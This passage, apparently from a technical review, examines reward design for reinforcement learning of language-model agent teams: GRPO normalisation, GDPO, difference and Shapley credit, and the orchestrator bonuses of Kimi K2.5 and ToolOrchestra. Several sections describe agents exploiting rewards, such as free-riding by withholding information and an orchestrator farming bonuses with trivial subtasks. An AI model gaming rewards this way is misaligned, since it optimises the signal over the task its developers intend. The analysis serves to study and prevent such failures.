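If 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and λ is 0.02, training makes a correct rollout less likely when it uses four more calls than average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this effect for penalties on long answers. It suggests setting the penalty strength so that an answer of average length with the highest reward doesn't get a negative advantage.

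### Subtracting only the mean

One solution is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, whose rewards have a small standard deviation. This problem arises even without auxiliary signals.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out this weight for 0-or-1 rewards and very large groups. If p is the success rate on a task, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by

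1 / √(p(1 − p))

The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Dr. GRPO gives every task a weight of 1.

Subtracting the mean also has a firm basis in theory. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it doesn't depend on the action, but the group mean does depend on it because it includes the rollout's own reward. Using the average reward of the other rollouts avoids this, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 for a group of four.

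Without the division, the penalty keeps the size the designer chose. At λ = 0.02, the four correct rollouts have advantages of 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. In a group where half the answers are correct, the outcome alone gives advantages of ±0.5, so correctness affects the advantage far more than a few calls do.

This can make a minor signal too weak to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a minor signal too strong, which is easy to miss because magnifying a small term sometimes helps. If every rollout in a group fails the task, the division turns a small difference in formatting into a full-strength learning signal about format. An experiment described below suggests that an agent may need that signal.

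Another option is to divide every advantage by a standard deviation calculated over the whole training batch. All groups then share one scale, and the penalty keeps its size relative to the outcome. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, training with a batch-level scale kept improving, although scaling each group separately worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model.

### Normalising each measurement separately

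A designer can also compute an advantage for each part of the reward and then add the advantages with chosen weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

In the all-correct group, the outcome part is zero because the outcomes are equal. The call-count part takes the values ±1.34 and ±0.45, multiplied by its weight. The table compares the three methods.

| Method | 6 calls | 8 calls | 10 calls | 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
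| Divide the total by its standard deviation, any λ above 0 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Subtract the mean only, λ = 0.02 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Normalise separately, weight 0.25 on calls | +0.34 | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

Separate normalisation restores the designer's control over the weight but discards the size of differences in call count. If three rollouts make 6 calls and one makes 7, the extra call gives that rollout an advantage of −1.73 before weighting, which is a larger penalty than the −1.34 for the rollout with 12 calls above.

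Equal weights can also give successes and failures similar advantages. In the four-rollout example, suppose outcome and call count both have a weight of 1. B, which answers correctly with 12 calls, then gets an advantage of 0.36, and C, which gives up after 2 calls, gets 0.33. If the weight on calls is 0.25 instead, B gets 0.84 and C gets −0.67.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced this method in *GDPO* (2026) because GRPO loses information when it adds up the rewards before normalising them. If two rollouts each have two rewards of 0 or 1 and one rollout earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, while separate normalisation gives twice the advantage for earning both. *GDPO* then divides all the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

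*MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed a related correction a few months earlier, which reweights each reward according to its variance so that all of them contribute evenly. It was meant to stop training from improving one objective at the expense of the others, and was tested on machine translation and instruction following rather than tool use.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools. The model received one reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of its calls and another of 0 or 1 for following the required output format. The table gives averages over five runs on BFCL-v3, a tool-calling benchmark.

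| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Divide the total by its standard deviation | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Subtract the mean only | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Normalise separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The agent trained without the division never learned the format. The format reward has a sixth of the range of the correctness reward, so it may have contributed too little without rescaling. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the advantage of separate normalisation over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of correct format.

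Separate normalisation doesn't make the effect of the weights fully predictable. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Short answers were easier to learn, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often it exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

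Giving the 7-billion-parameter model the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this gate, separate normalisation gave 57.7% accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.1% without the gate. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit. The choice of formula described in the previous section therefore still matters when rewards are normalised separately.

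*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that searches for tools and then runs independent calls in parallel. It normalised three rewards separately, with a weight of 1 for the final answer and finding the right tools, 0.5 for well-ordered plans, and 0.25 for correct formatting. Success on the ToolBench benchmark was 49.7% with separate normalisation and 47.0% when the same rewards were added up before normalisation. On API-Bank, the figures were 24% and 14%, but this benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the gap amounts to five tasks.

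The agent trained on the summed rewards used more of the right tools on ToolBench but completed fewer tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that the sum favoured tool coverage over success. They also used a gate, so that plans earned rewards only to the extent that the final answer was good. Removing the gate lowered success on ToolBench from 49.7% to 40.6%, a larger drop than summing the rewards caused. On API-Bank, removing the gate lowered success only from 24% to 20%, so it mattered less than the normalisation. Although a team of five agents produced the initial demonstrations, the reinforcement learning trained only one 4-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show how to divide a reward among agents.

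### Who pays for a call

Suppose that a tool call carries a penalty of 0.1 and raises a three-agent team's chance of success by 0.2. If a success earns a reward of 1, the call adds 0.1 to the team's expected reward. But if the agents split the reward for success equally and each bears the penalty for its own calls, the caller gains an expected 0.067 and loses 0.1, so training discourages the call.

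The opposite mistake, giving every agent the full reward for success but subtracting only the average cost per agent, leads to overuse. With three agents and a success reward of 1, a call with a cost of 0.1 reduces the caller's reward by only 0.033. If the call raises the chance of success by 0.05, the caller gains 0.017 on average while the team loses 0.05.

| Credit for success | Cost of the call | Caller's gain if success rises by 0.2 | Caller's gain if success rises by 0.05 |
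|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | +0.100 | −0.050 |
| One third | Full | −0.033 | −0.083 |
| Full | One third | +0.167 | +0.017 |
| One third | One third | +0.033 | −0.017 |

An agent makes the right choice about whether to make a call when its share of the credit equals its share of the cost. When the shares differ, its errors grow with the size of the team. In a team of ten, an agent that gets a tenth of the credit but bears the full cost of its call breaks even only if the call raises the chance of success by 100 percentage points. If it gets full credit and bears a tenth of the cost, it breaks even at an increase of one percentage point.

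If both shares are one third, multiplying the agent's total reward by three has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any common factor. The simplest correct method is to subtract all the penalties from the team's outcome reward and give every agent the same total.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, used such a reward for teams of identical agents that decide for themselves when to send and read messages. A team earns

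1 − 0.25 × (tokens used by all agents / tokens allowed for all agents)

if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875. Every token of every agent gets the same advantage, which comes from comparing eight attempts by the whole team. Jha and colleagues chose not to add up the agents' individual successes, because a larger team would then earn more simply for having more members.

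### Free-riding and lazy agents

An agent free-rides when it benefits from its teammates' work without doing its share. Jha and colleagues tested how the reward affects free-riding. In one task, each of four agents received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit all four numbers in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with the team reward, but 13% of the time when each agent earned a reward only for submitting the right list itself.

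Under the individual reward, agents increasingly read the other agents' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so each agent does best by waiting for the rest to share, but if they all wait, none of them can complete the list.

Individual rewards caused no such problem when agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit. Agents with individual rewards had a success rate that didn't differ significantly from that of teams with a shared reward. Each agent could reach the exit alone, and reports from the others helped it earn its own reward. Communication still mattered, because disabling messages lowered the success rate of teams with a shared reward by 19 percentage points. The experiments used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact differences may not replicate, but the gap between 93% and 13%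 is large.

A shared reward removes the incentive to withhold information, but it can still produce a lazy agent, which contributes little because its teammates earn the reward without it. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of tasks alone and 82% with a helper. The team still usually succeeds when the helper does nothing, and each time such a rollout scores above its group's average, training makes the helper's inaction more likely. The team succeeds slightly more often when the helper does useful work, but it would take about 3,000 rollouts with help and 3,000 without for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

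If the helper rarely says anything useful, the strong agent can learn to ignore it, so later attempts to help have even less effect. In the private-number task, by contrast, the team cannot succeed if an agent stays silent, so the shared reward gives a strong signal. Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent sent its number to the others exactly once.

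Doing little is sometimes the right choice for an agent. If the helper's work carries a penalty of 0.03 per task and adds only 0.02 to the chance of success, the team does better when the helper stays idle. A bonus for activity would then reward useless work. To tell whether an agent's inactivity is a fault, the designer has to measure what the team achieves with and without that agent's contribution.

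### Rewarding each role for its own work

A role-specific reward scores each agent on its own part of the task. A searcher might earn credit for finding the required evidence, and a writer for the final answer. This needs no extra rollouts, but it needs a way to check each part, and some parts, such as an orchestrator's plan, have no single right answer.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu et al., 2026) tests such a reward in a team where three voters solve a mathematics problem and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. Normally every agent received 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so a voter with a wrong answer still earned 1 when the final answer was correct. In another run, each voter earned a reward only for its own answer.

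Even with this correction, the voters were less accurate late in training than the same model trained alone with reinforcement learning. The shared reward widened the gap but didn't cause it. Better credit assignment can therefore remove one source of error without making the team's members as accurate as agents trained separately.

A role-specific reward also needs to be connected to the team's result. A searcher that earns 1 for each relevant page has reason to collect pages the writer doesn't need. In the private-number task, an extreme case, rewarding each agent for its own list removed the reason to share the information.

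### Measuring what one agent contributed

A difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had without one agent's contribution:

difference reward = G(full team) − G(team without the agent)

An agent's difference reward is G, the team's total reward including costs, minus a term that doesn't depend on what the agent did. Any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. The call that costs 0.1 and adds 0.2 to the chance of success raises the caller's expected difference reward by 0.1, so the caller has reason to make it. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out the theory behind such rewards around 2001.

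With language models, the score depends on how "without the agent" is defined. The software could delete the agent's messages, replace them with a default message or give its job to a weaker model.

Group-relative training also requires a separate estimate, for each rollout, of how well the team would have done without the agent. If the designer subtracts the same estimate from the reward of every rollout on a task, subtracting the group mean cancels it, and the advantages don't change. To get an estimate for a single rollout, the software can, for example, keep what the other searchers found, remove one searcher's report and have the writer answer again.

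This takes one partial rerun for each agent in each rollout, or 24 reruns for three agents and a group of eight rollouts. A single rerun is also noisy because the writer's answers vary. If the success rate is 50%, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 reruns.

Difference rewards can fail to credit useful work when more than one agent does it. Suppose two searchers find the same necessary fact and a writer uses it to answer correctly. The writer's difference reward is 1 because the team would fail without the writer, but each searcher's is 0 because the other searcher would still have found the fact.

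A Shapley value handles duplication by averaging how much each agent adds when it joins the team, over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Of the six possible orders here, the writer completes the team in four, and each searcher completes it in one.

| Agent | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First searcher | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Second searcher | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
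| Writer | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's reward, apart from rounding, and give the searchers some credit. But this credit can encourage duplicate work. If each search lowers the team's reward by 0.1, the reward is 0.8 when both searchers work and 0.9 when only one does. Each searcher's Shapley value is still positive, at 0.07, so both have reason to continue. Their difference rewards are −0.1, which correctly discourages the second search. But if both searchers learn from this signal at the same time, they may both stop, and the team then fails.

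Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Sampling a few of the orders in which the agents could join the team takes less computation but gives noisier values. Zhang lists SHARP as a method that assigns Shapley-based credit to the agents in a language-model team.

A designer can apply the same idea to a single message. The software keeps the conversation up to that point, replaces the message with an alternative and lets the team finish. The experiment described earlier with the mathematics reasoner and its helper made this kind of comparison by continuing the same partial solution from three different explanations. Testing three alternatives for each of ten messages takes 30 completions per rollout, or 240 for a group of eight rollouts. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only C3 explicitly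 estimates credit for messages counterfactually.

A learned critic can replace the reruns if its predictions are accurate. COMA, an older multi-agent method, trains a network to predict the team's return for any combination of actions. An agent's advantage is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over the actions it could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. This average is much harder to compute for language models, because their possible actions include every message they could write.

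*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead. In it, two to four simulated robots work together on tasks such as herding sheep. At every step, the judge compares images from each pair of robots and picks the robot that is contributing more to the team. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a score for each robot. The judge sees each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, to reduce bias from the order, so four robots need 12 judgments per step.

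More comparisons reduce random errors, but the scores approach the judge's opinions rather than the robots' true contributions. They match Shapley values only if the judge's preferences do. The method outperformed its baselines, but the tests used robots and learning algorithms that assign credit step by step. The scores enter training through potential-based shaping, so they would have no effect in basic GRPO.

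### Comparing each agent with itself

In many teams, some agents act more often than others or act only on difficult tasks. Suppose a repair agent joins only when a first attempt looks wrong. In a group of four rollouts, two succeed without it. It joins the other two, and one succeeds while the other fails. The team's average reward is 0.75, so the repair agent gets an advantage of 0.58 for its success and −1.73 for its failure. Its actions have a negative advantage on average because it works only on the hard cases.

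Dr. MAS, a 2026 method for training language-model teams, normalises rewards separately for each agent. The repair agent's own average reward is 0.5, so its success gets +1 and its failure gets −1. This takes no extra rollouts. If every agent acts exactly once in every rollout and all receive the same reward, the calculation gives the same advantages as ordinary GRPO.

Zeng and colleagues used this normalisation in all their main experiments, so their results don't show how much it helps. It also gives a useful agent and a useless one the same advantage if they took part in the same rollouts, because both receive the team's reward.

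A separate problem is that agents that produce more samples can dominate the update. If an orchestrator writes one plan and ten sub-agents each write one response, the sub-agents produce ten of the eleven samples. Zeng and colleagues describe several corrections. M-GRPO duplicates or drops sub-agent samples to reach a fixed number, while WideSeek-R1 and Recursive Agent Optimization reduce the weight of sub-agents' samples.

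### One model for all roles or one for each

Agents can share one set of parameters or learn separate ones. Zeng and colleagues compared the two arrangements for three kinds of team, three model sizes and two subjects (mathematics and programming). Training kept each model's original parameters fixed and adjusted an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The agents either shared one adapter or had a separate adapter for each role. With separate adapters, the three voters in the voting team used one and the aggregator used another.

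Separate adapters usually learned faster and reached a higher peak. The table gives the voting team's accuracy on mathematics.

| Model size | Team before training | Shared adapter | Separate adapters | Single agent trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.7% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| 1.7B | 31.2% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 49.9% |
| 4B | 53.0% | 59.4% | 68.2% | 66.6% |

The voting team's advantage over a single agent disappears when the model trained as a single agent also gets the benefit of voting. Zeng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model alone, then used it in all the voting team's roles without further training, and it reached about 71%.

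The shared adapter learned slowly because the software averaged the training loss over the tokens of each output. A 50-token verdict counted as much as a 5,000-token solution, so each token of the verdict had 100 times the weight of a token in the solution. On mathematics tasks, the agent that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs than the others and accounted for far more than its share of the update, so the agents that solved the problems learned slowly.

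In one voting run, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each role's loss by its average output length. The shared adapter then learned almost as fast as separate adapters and reached a similar peak. On programming tasks, the roles contributed nearly equally to the update from the start, and shared and separate adapters differed little except in one kind of team.

With separate adapters, accuracy on mathematics fell after its peak in the larger voting and orchestrator teams, while three teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models with shared adapters stayed near their peak accuracy. The three voters produced three times as many samples as the aggregator, so the software updated their adapter three times per training step. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline without slowing learning. Accuracy also declined with the reweighted shared adapter, so sharing parameters doesn't by itself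 prevent the problem.

A generator and an evaluator learned to work together from a shared outcome reward, without a separate measure of each one's contribution. The generator wrote an answer, and the evaluator accepted it or sent it back. With separate adapters, the evaluator learned to return answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to finish them on the next turn. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the team reached 57.6% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 49.9% for a single agent. Part of this gain came from having more room to write, and letting a single agent write a longer answer closed most of the gap for the two larger models.

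Zeng and colleagues trained each team once, on problems that needed no tools, but their finding about output length still matters for tool penalties. Tool calls are often short, so if the loss is averaged over each output, an agent that mostly makes calls may contribute a large share of a shared model's update. A penalty on those calls could then affect the model more than one would expect from its weight in the reward. In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trains the orchestrator and keeps its sub-agents fixed, which avoids dividing credit among several learning agents.

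## Rewarding an orchestrator for speed and cost

An orchestrator mainly decides whether to split a task, how many sub-agents to create, and which models and tools to pay for. Because other agents do the resulting work, the orchestrator's reward has to reflect the time and money that the whole team spends, even if the orchestrator is the only agent that learns. Published rewards for orchestrators penalize quite different things, and some penalize time but not total work.

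### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator has ordinary tools, such as web search and a code interpreter, and two more for managing sub-agents. One creates a sub-agent with a name and written instructions that define its role. The other assigns a task to a sub-agent, which works on it separately and returns a single message. The orchestrator chooses how many sub-agents to create and can run several at once.

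The sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training, and PARL never updates these copies. The learning algorithm treats a sub-agent's message as an observation, like a page of search results. Moonshot gives credit assignment and stability as its reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Credit assignment is difficult because the final answer can be correct even when a sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong because of one bad report among ten good ones. Training would be less stable if the sub-agents also learned, because the orchestrator would have to keep adapting to their changing abilities.

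Freezing the sub-agents solves only part of the credit problem. An orchestrator that creates twelve sub-agents still receives one reward for the whole rollout, which doesn't show which of the twelve assignments helped. Freezing also limits what the team can learn. If a sub-agent tends to leave important details out of its reports, the orchestrator can only learn to write clearer instructions or to check the reports.

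To save computation, Moonshot first trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents and then switches to larger ones. The switch may change the best way to divide a task, because weaker sub-agents need smaller and simpler assignments.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour dividing the work. Some require searching many independent sources, and some require several lines of reasoning that come together only at the end. Others involve analysing long documents or downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, so it has to discover the advantage by trial and error.

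### Two temporary bonuses

The PARL reward has three terms:

reward = task performance + λ₁ × creation + λ₂ × finish rate

Task performance measures the success and quality of the final result. The creation term, which *Kimi K2.5* calls an instantiation reward, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. The finish rate rewards it when sub-agents complete their subtasks.

The creation term counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. This can happen even when delegation would eventually work better. Suppose an orchestrator solves 50% of tasks alone but only 35% with sub-agents, because it hasn't yet learned to write good assignments. Training on success alone makes it delegate less, so it gets less practice at delegating. A creation bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating to 0.55, above the 0.5 for working alone,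 so the orchestrator keeps practising. If practice then raises its success rate with sub-agents to 70%, delegation earns more even without the bonus. Call-count collapse, described earlier, happens the same way with tool calls.

But rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents encourages spurious parallelism, in which it creates many of them without dividing the work usefully. The finish rate is meant to prevent this, and the table uses invented weights to show how well it does. The orchestrator earns 0.02 for each sub-agent it creates, and λ₂ is 0.5. The final answer is the same in all three cases.

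| Orchestrator's behaviour | Creation bonus | Finish bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 useful subtasks, all finished | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 20 vague subtasks, 5 finished | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 20 trivial subtasks, all finished | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the finish bonus, the vague subtasks earn slightly less than the useful ones instead of far more. But trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date twenty times, earn the most, because every sub-agent finishes and the finish rate doesn't measure whether the subtasks were worth assigning.

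Moonshot therefore anneals both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the final policy depends on task performance. Once both reach zero, all three orchestrators in the table would earn the same reward, which would do little to discourage one that had learned to create trivial subtasks. The orchestrator can still collapse if the creation bonus falls too early. In the earlier example, working alone becomes the better choice again if the bonus drops to 0.1 before success with sub-agents passes 40%.

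Annealing the bonus in PARL gradually reduces its influence because the update subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If it did divide, even a tiny bonus would keep its full influence in groups where every answer is correct, as with the tool penalties in the previous section.

### Critical steps

The bonuses fade, but a limit on time remains. Moonshot measures time in critical steps, the length of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. A rollout consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents, and the stage lasts until the slowest sub-agent finishes:

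critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 4, 6 and 3 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 6 = 7 critical steps, although the team ran 1 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 14 steps in total. The table shows how the two counts change with the division of work.

| How the team works | Critical steps | Total steps |
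|---|---|---|
| Three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 3 steps | 7 | 14 |
| A fourth sub-agent takes 6 steps and finds nothing | 7 | 20 |
| Two sub-agents share the 6-step job equally | 5 | 14 |
| The orchestrator does the 13 steps of work itself | 13 | 13 |

Dividing the longest job makes the team faster and reduces the critical steps from 7 to 5. Adding a useless fourth sub-agent instead raises the total work by 43% but leaves the critical steps at 7. Fifty such sub-agents would raise the total to 314 steps, still with 7 critical steps. The measure therefore penalises latency but not computation. Zhang describes critical steps as penalising padded work, but this formula penalises padding only when it takes longer than the slowest useful sub-agent.

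Moonshot limits rollouts by critical steps. Suppose the limit is 20 and a task requires reading twelve documents, at four steps each. An orchestrator working alone would need 48 steps and exceed the limit. With twelve sub-agents, it needs only 5 critical steps for the reading, which leaves 15 for the rest of the task. Rewarding task performance therefore favours parallel work even after the bonuses have gone. Moonshot treats speed as part of the goal, and creating and finishing subtasks only as aids to learning. But the limit doesn't reward finishing early, so a correct answer after 19 critical steps earns as much as one after 5.

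Training delays distort wall-clock time but don't affect a step count. However, a step count treats a one-second search and a ten-minute download as equally long. It also assumes that every sub-agent can start at once. If the hardware can run only ten at a time, 100 sub-agents with 6 steps each need ten rounds, or about 60 steps in sequence, while the formula counts 6.

### Results and missing comparisons

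Moonshot compared the trained team, which it calls Agent Swarm, with Kimi K2.5 working as a single agent. In the WideSearch benchmark, an agent collects many facts into a table, and the score combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of required items found. Moonshot's own benchmark includes downloading files in bulk, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

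| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 points |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 points |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 points |

Most of the difference on BrowseComp may come from the single agent's limited context rather than from teamwork. The single agent automatically failed any task whose record outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. Sub-agents avoid this problem because each keeps its own record and returns only a summary. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history at a set length and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the team's advantage to 3.5 points. The BrowseComp figures also come from single runs, while the WideSearch figures are averages of four runs.

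The gain in speed is larger. Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a target score on WideSearch. The team was 3 times as fast as the single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. As the target rose, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline.

These comparisons don't hold total work constant. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so a group of ten sub-agents could make 1,000 tool calls in one stage. Moonshot doesn't report the team's total token count or bill, so a buyer can't tell how much the extra speed would cost.

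The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of PARL, because they change the training and the way of working at the same time. An orchestrator without PARL training, using the same sub-agents and tools, would show how much of the gain comes from simply having a team. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't include this comparison, and it has no ablations that:

- remove the creation term or the finish rate;
- keep the two weights constant instead of annealing them;
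- train the sub-agents together with the orchestrator.

It also gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, no annealing schedule, and no exact formula for either bonus. Zhang concludes that the published material is enough to identify the method but not to reproduce it.

The training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together. This fits Moonshot's account, but the creation term rewards parallelism, so parallelism would increase somewhat even if it didn't help. One published demonstration is also ambiguous. The orchestrator analysed 24 hours of video by creating 32 sub-agents, one for each file, and later created nine more to cut clips. This was a sensible division of work, but the orchestrator's reasoning cited a standing instruction to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. The demonstration shows that the orchestrator could carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show that training taught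 it when to make one.

### Kimi K2.6 and K3

Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a later help page, describes the method slightly differently from the original K2.5 technical report. It lists "true parallelism achieved" as one of three rewards, which sounds like a reward for measured speed that an idle sub-agent would not earn. The K2.5 report describes a reward for creating sub-agents, and the finish rate would hardly be necessary if that reward already measured useful parallelism. The help page may describe a change in K2.6 or use looser language, so the technical report is the better authority on K2.5.

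K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows no evident change to the method. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't mention PARL or Agent Swarm. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that covers the K3 version, still names PARL as the training method. It also claims 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent, whereas the K2.5 report gives that range for execution time.

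K3 also weakens the argument for using a team to store a long search. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a context window of one million tokens and without discarding any history, while the K2.5 team scored 78.4%. K3 is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer window. But a model that can keep the whole search in its context has less need of sub-agents for storage, so the case for them rests more on speed.

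### ToolOrchestra: letting the user set the weights

Kimi's orchestrator divides work among copies of similar ability, but other orchestrators must choose between cheap and expensive models. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to direct larger models, including GPT-5, along with web search and a code interpreter. They had found that existing models made biased choices when prompted to do this job. GPT-5 sent most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of price.

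The reward covers the outcome, the cost in dollars, the wall-clock time and the number of times the orchestrator used each tool. Su and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. They scale each measurement within the group of rollouts on the same task, so that the worst rollout gets 0 and the best gets 1. If all the rollouts have the same value, that measurement counts as 0 for all of them.
2. They multiply each scaled measurement by a preference weight between 0 and 1 and add up the results.
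3. They replace the total with 0 if the rollout failed to solve the task.

The last step is a gate, so a failed rollout gets no reward, however little it cost. Suppose every call in the four-rollout example costs one cent, and the weights are 1 for the outcome, 0.5 for cost and 0 for everything else.

| Rollout | Cost | Scaled cost score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | $0.06 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
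| B: correct | $0.12 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| C: wrong | $0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D: wrong | $0.15 | 0.00 | 0 |

A earns more than B, and both earn more than the failures. C has the highest cost score in the group, but the gate cancels it. In a group with both successes and failures, a correct rollout always earns at least the outcome weight, because the scaled measurements can't be negative.

The failed rollouts still affect the rewards of the correct ones, because they help set the ends of the scale. If D had cost $0.45 instead of $0.15, A's reward would be 1.45 and B's 1.38. The gap between them would shrink from 0.23 to 0.07, although neither rollout had changed. Setting the scale from the correct rollouts only would avoid this.

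When every rollout succeeds, the outcome measurement doesn't distinguish them, so only the efficiency terms determine how they rank. If four correct rollouts cost 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 cents, the scaling stretches these tiny differences into scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, as if the last rollout had been extremely wasteful.

Su and colleagues discard groups in which the standard deviation of the rewards is below 0.1, because nearly identical rollouts provide little to learn from and can make training unstable. In the example above, the standard deviation after scaling is 0.19 when cost has a weight of 0.5, so the filter keeps the group. With a weight of 0.2 it is 0.07, and the filter removes the group. But with that weight it would also remove a group with costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cents, because the filter is applied after scaling, which discards the real size of the cost differences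 and gives both groups the same scores.

### Preferences for particular tools

The preference weights let one orchestrator serve users with different priorities. One user may prefer to search local files to keep data private, while another may want the wider coverage of the internet. Su and colleagues used one language model to write preference instructions with matching weights, and a second to check that each instruction agreed with its weights. During training, the orchestrator receives the instruction, and its reward is calculated using the matching weights.

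A positive weight on a tool rewards a rollout for using it more often than the other rollouts do. If the weight on local search is 1, a correct rollout with ten local searches earns more from this term than one with two, even if two were enough. The weight on cost discourages the extra searches, but only weakly if local searches are cheap. Measuring a tool's share of all searches would better capture a preference for that tool over another. The formula also has no negative weights, so it can't directly penalise a tool that the user wants to avoid.

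Su and colleagues vary the available tools and their prices between training tasks, so the orchestrator has to respond to the prices it is given instead of memorising which model is cheapest. The learned policy therefore needn't become obsolete when prices change after training, which is otherwise a weakness of using money as a signal.

The use of wall-clock time is harder to defend. A busy server may slow only some rollouts in a group, and scaling within the group removes only delays that affect all of them equally.

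Su and colleagues reported these results in November 2025:

- On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the orchestrator scored 37.1% and GPT-5 scored 35.1%. The orchestrator was 2.5 times as efficient.
- On τ²-bench and FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning, it outperformed GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost.
- On τ²-bench, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps.

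The small orchestrator model did better than GPT-5 alone, but it could use GPT-5 selectively as one of its tools, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model was more capable.

The scores are out of date. By February 2026, Moonshot was reporting 50.2% on HLE with tools for Kimi K2.5, 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.5% for GPT-5.2, and more capable models have appeared since. The cost ratios depend on 2025 model prices, so they may not hold for current models either.

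### ParaManager and Puppeteer

ParaManager, the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator from *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, can make up to four calls at once, to tools or to other models. Its reward adds four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- The outcome score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The format score is the share of rounds in which the orchestrator followed the required output format.
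- The diversity score gives half a point for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and half a point for using at least three different tools.
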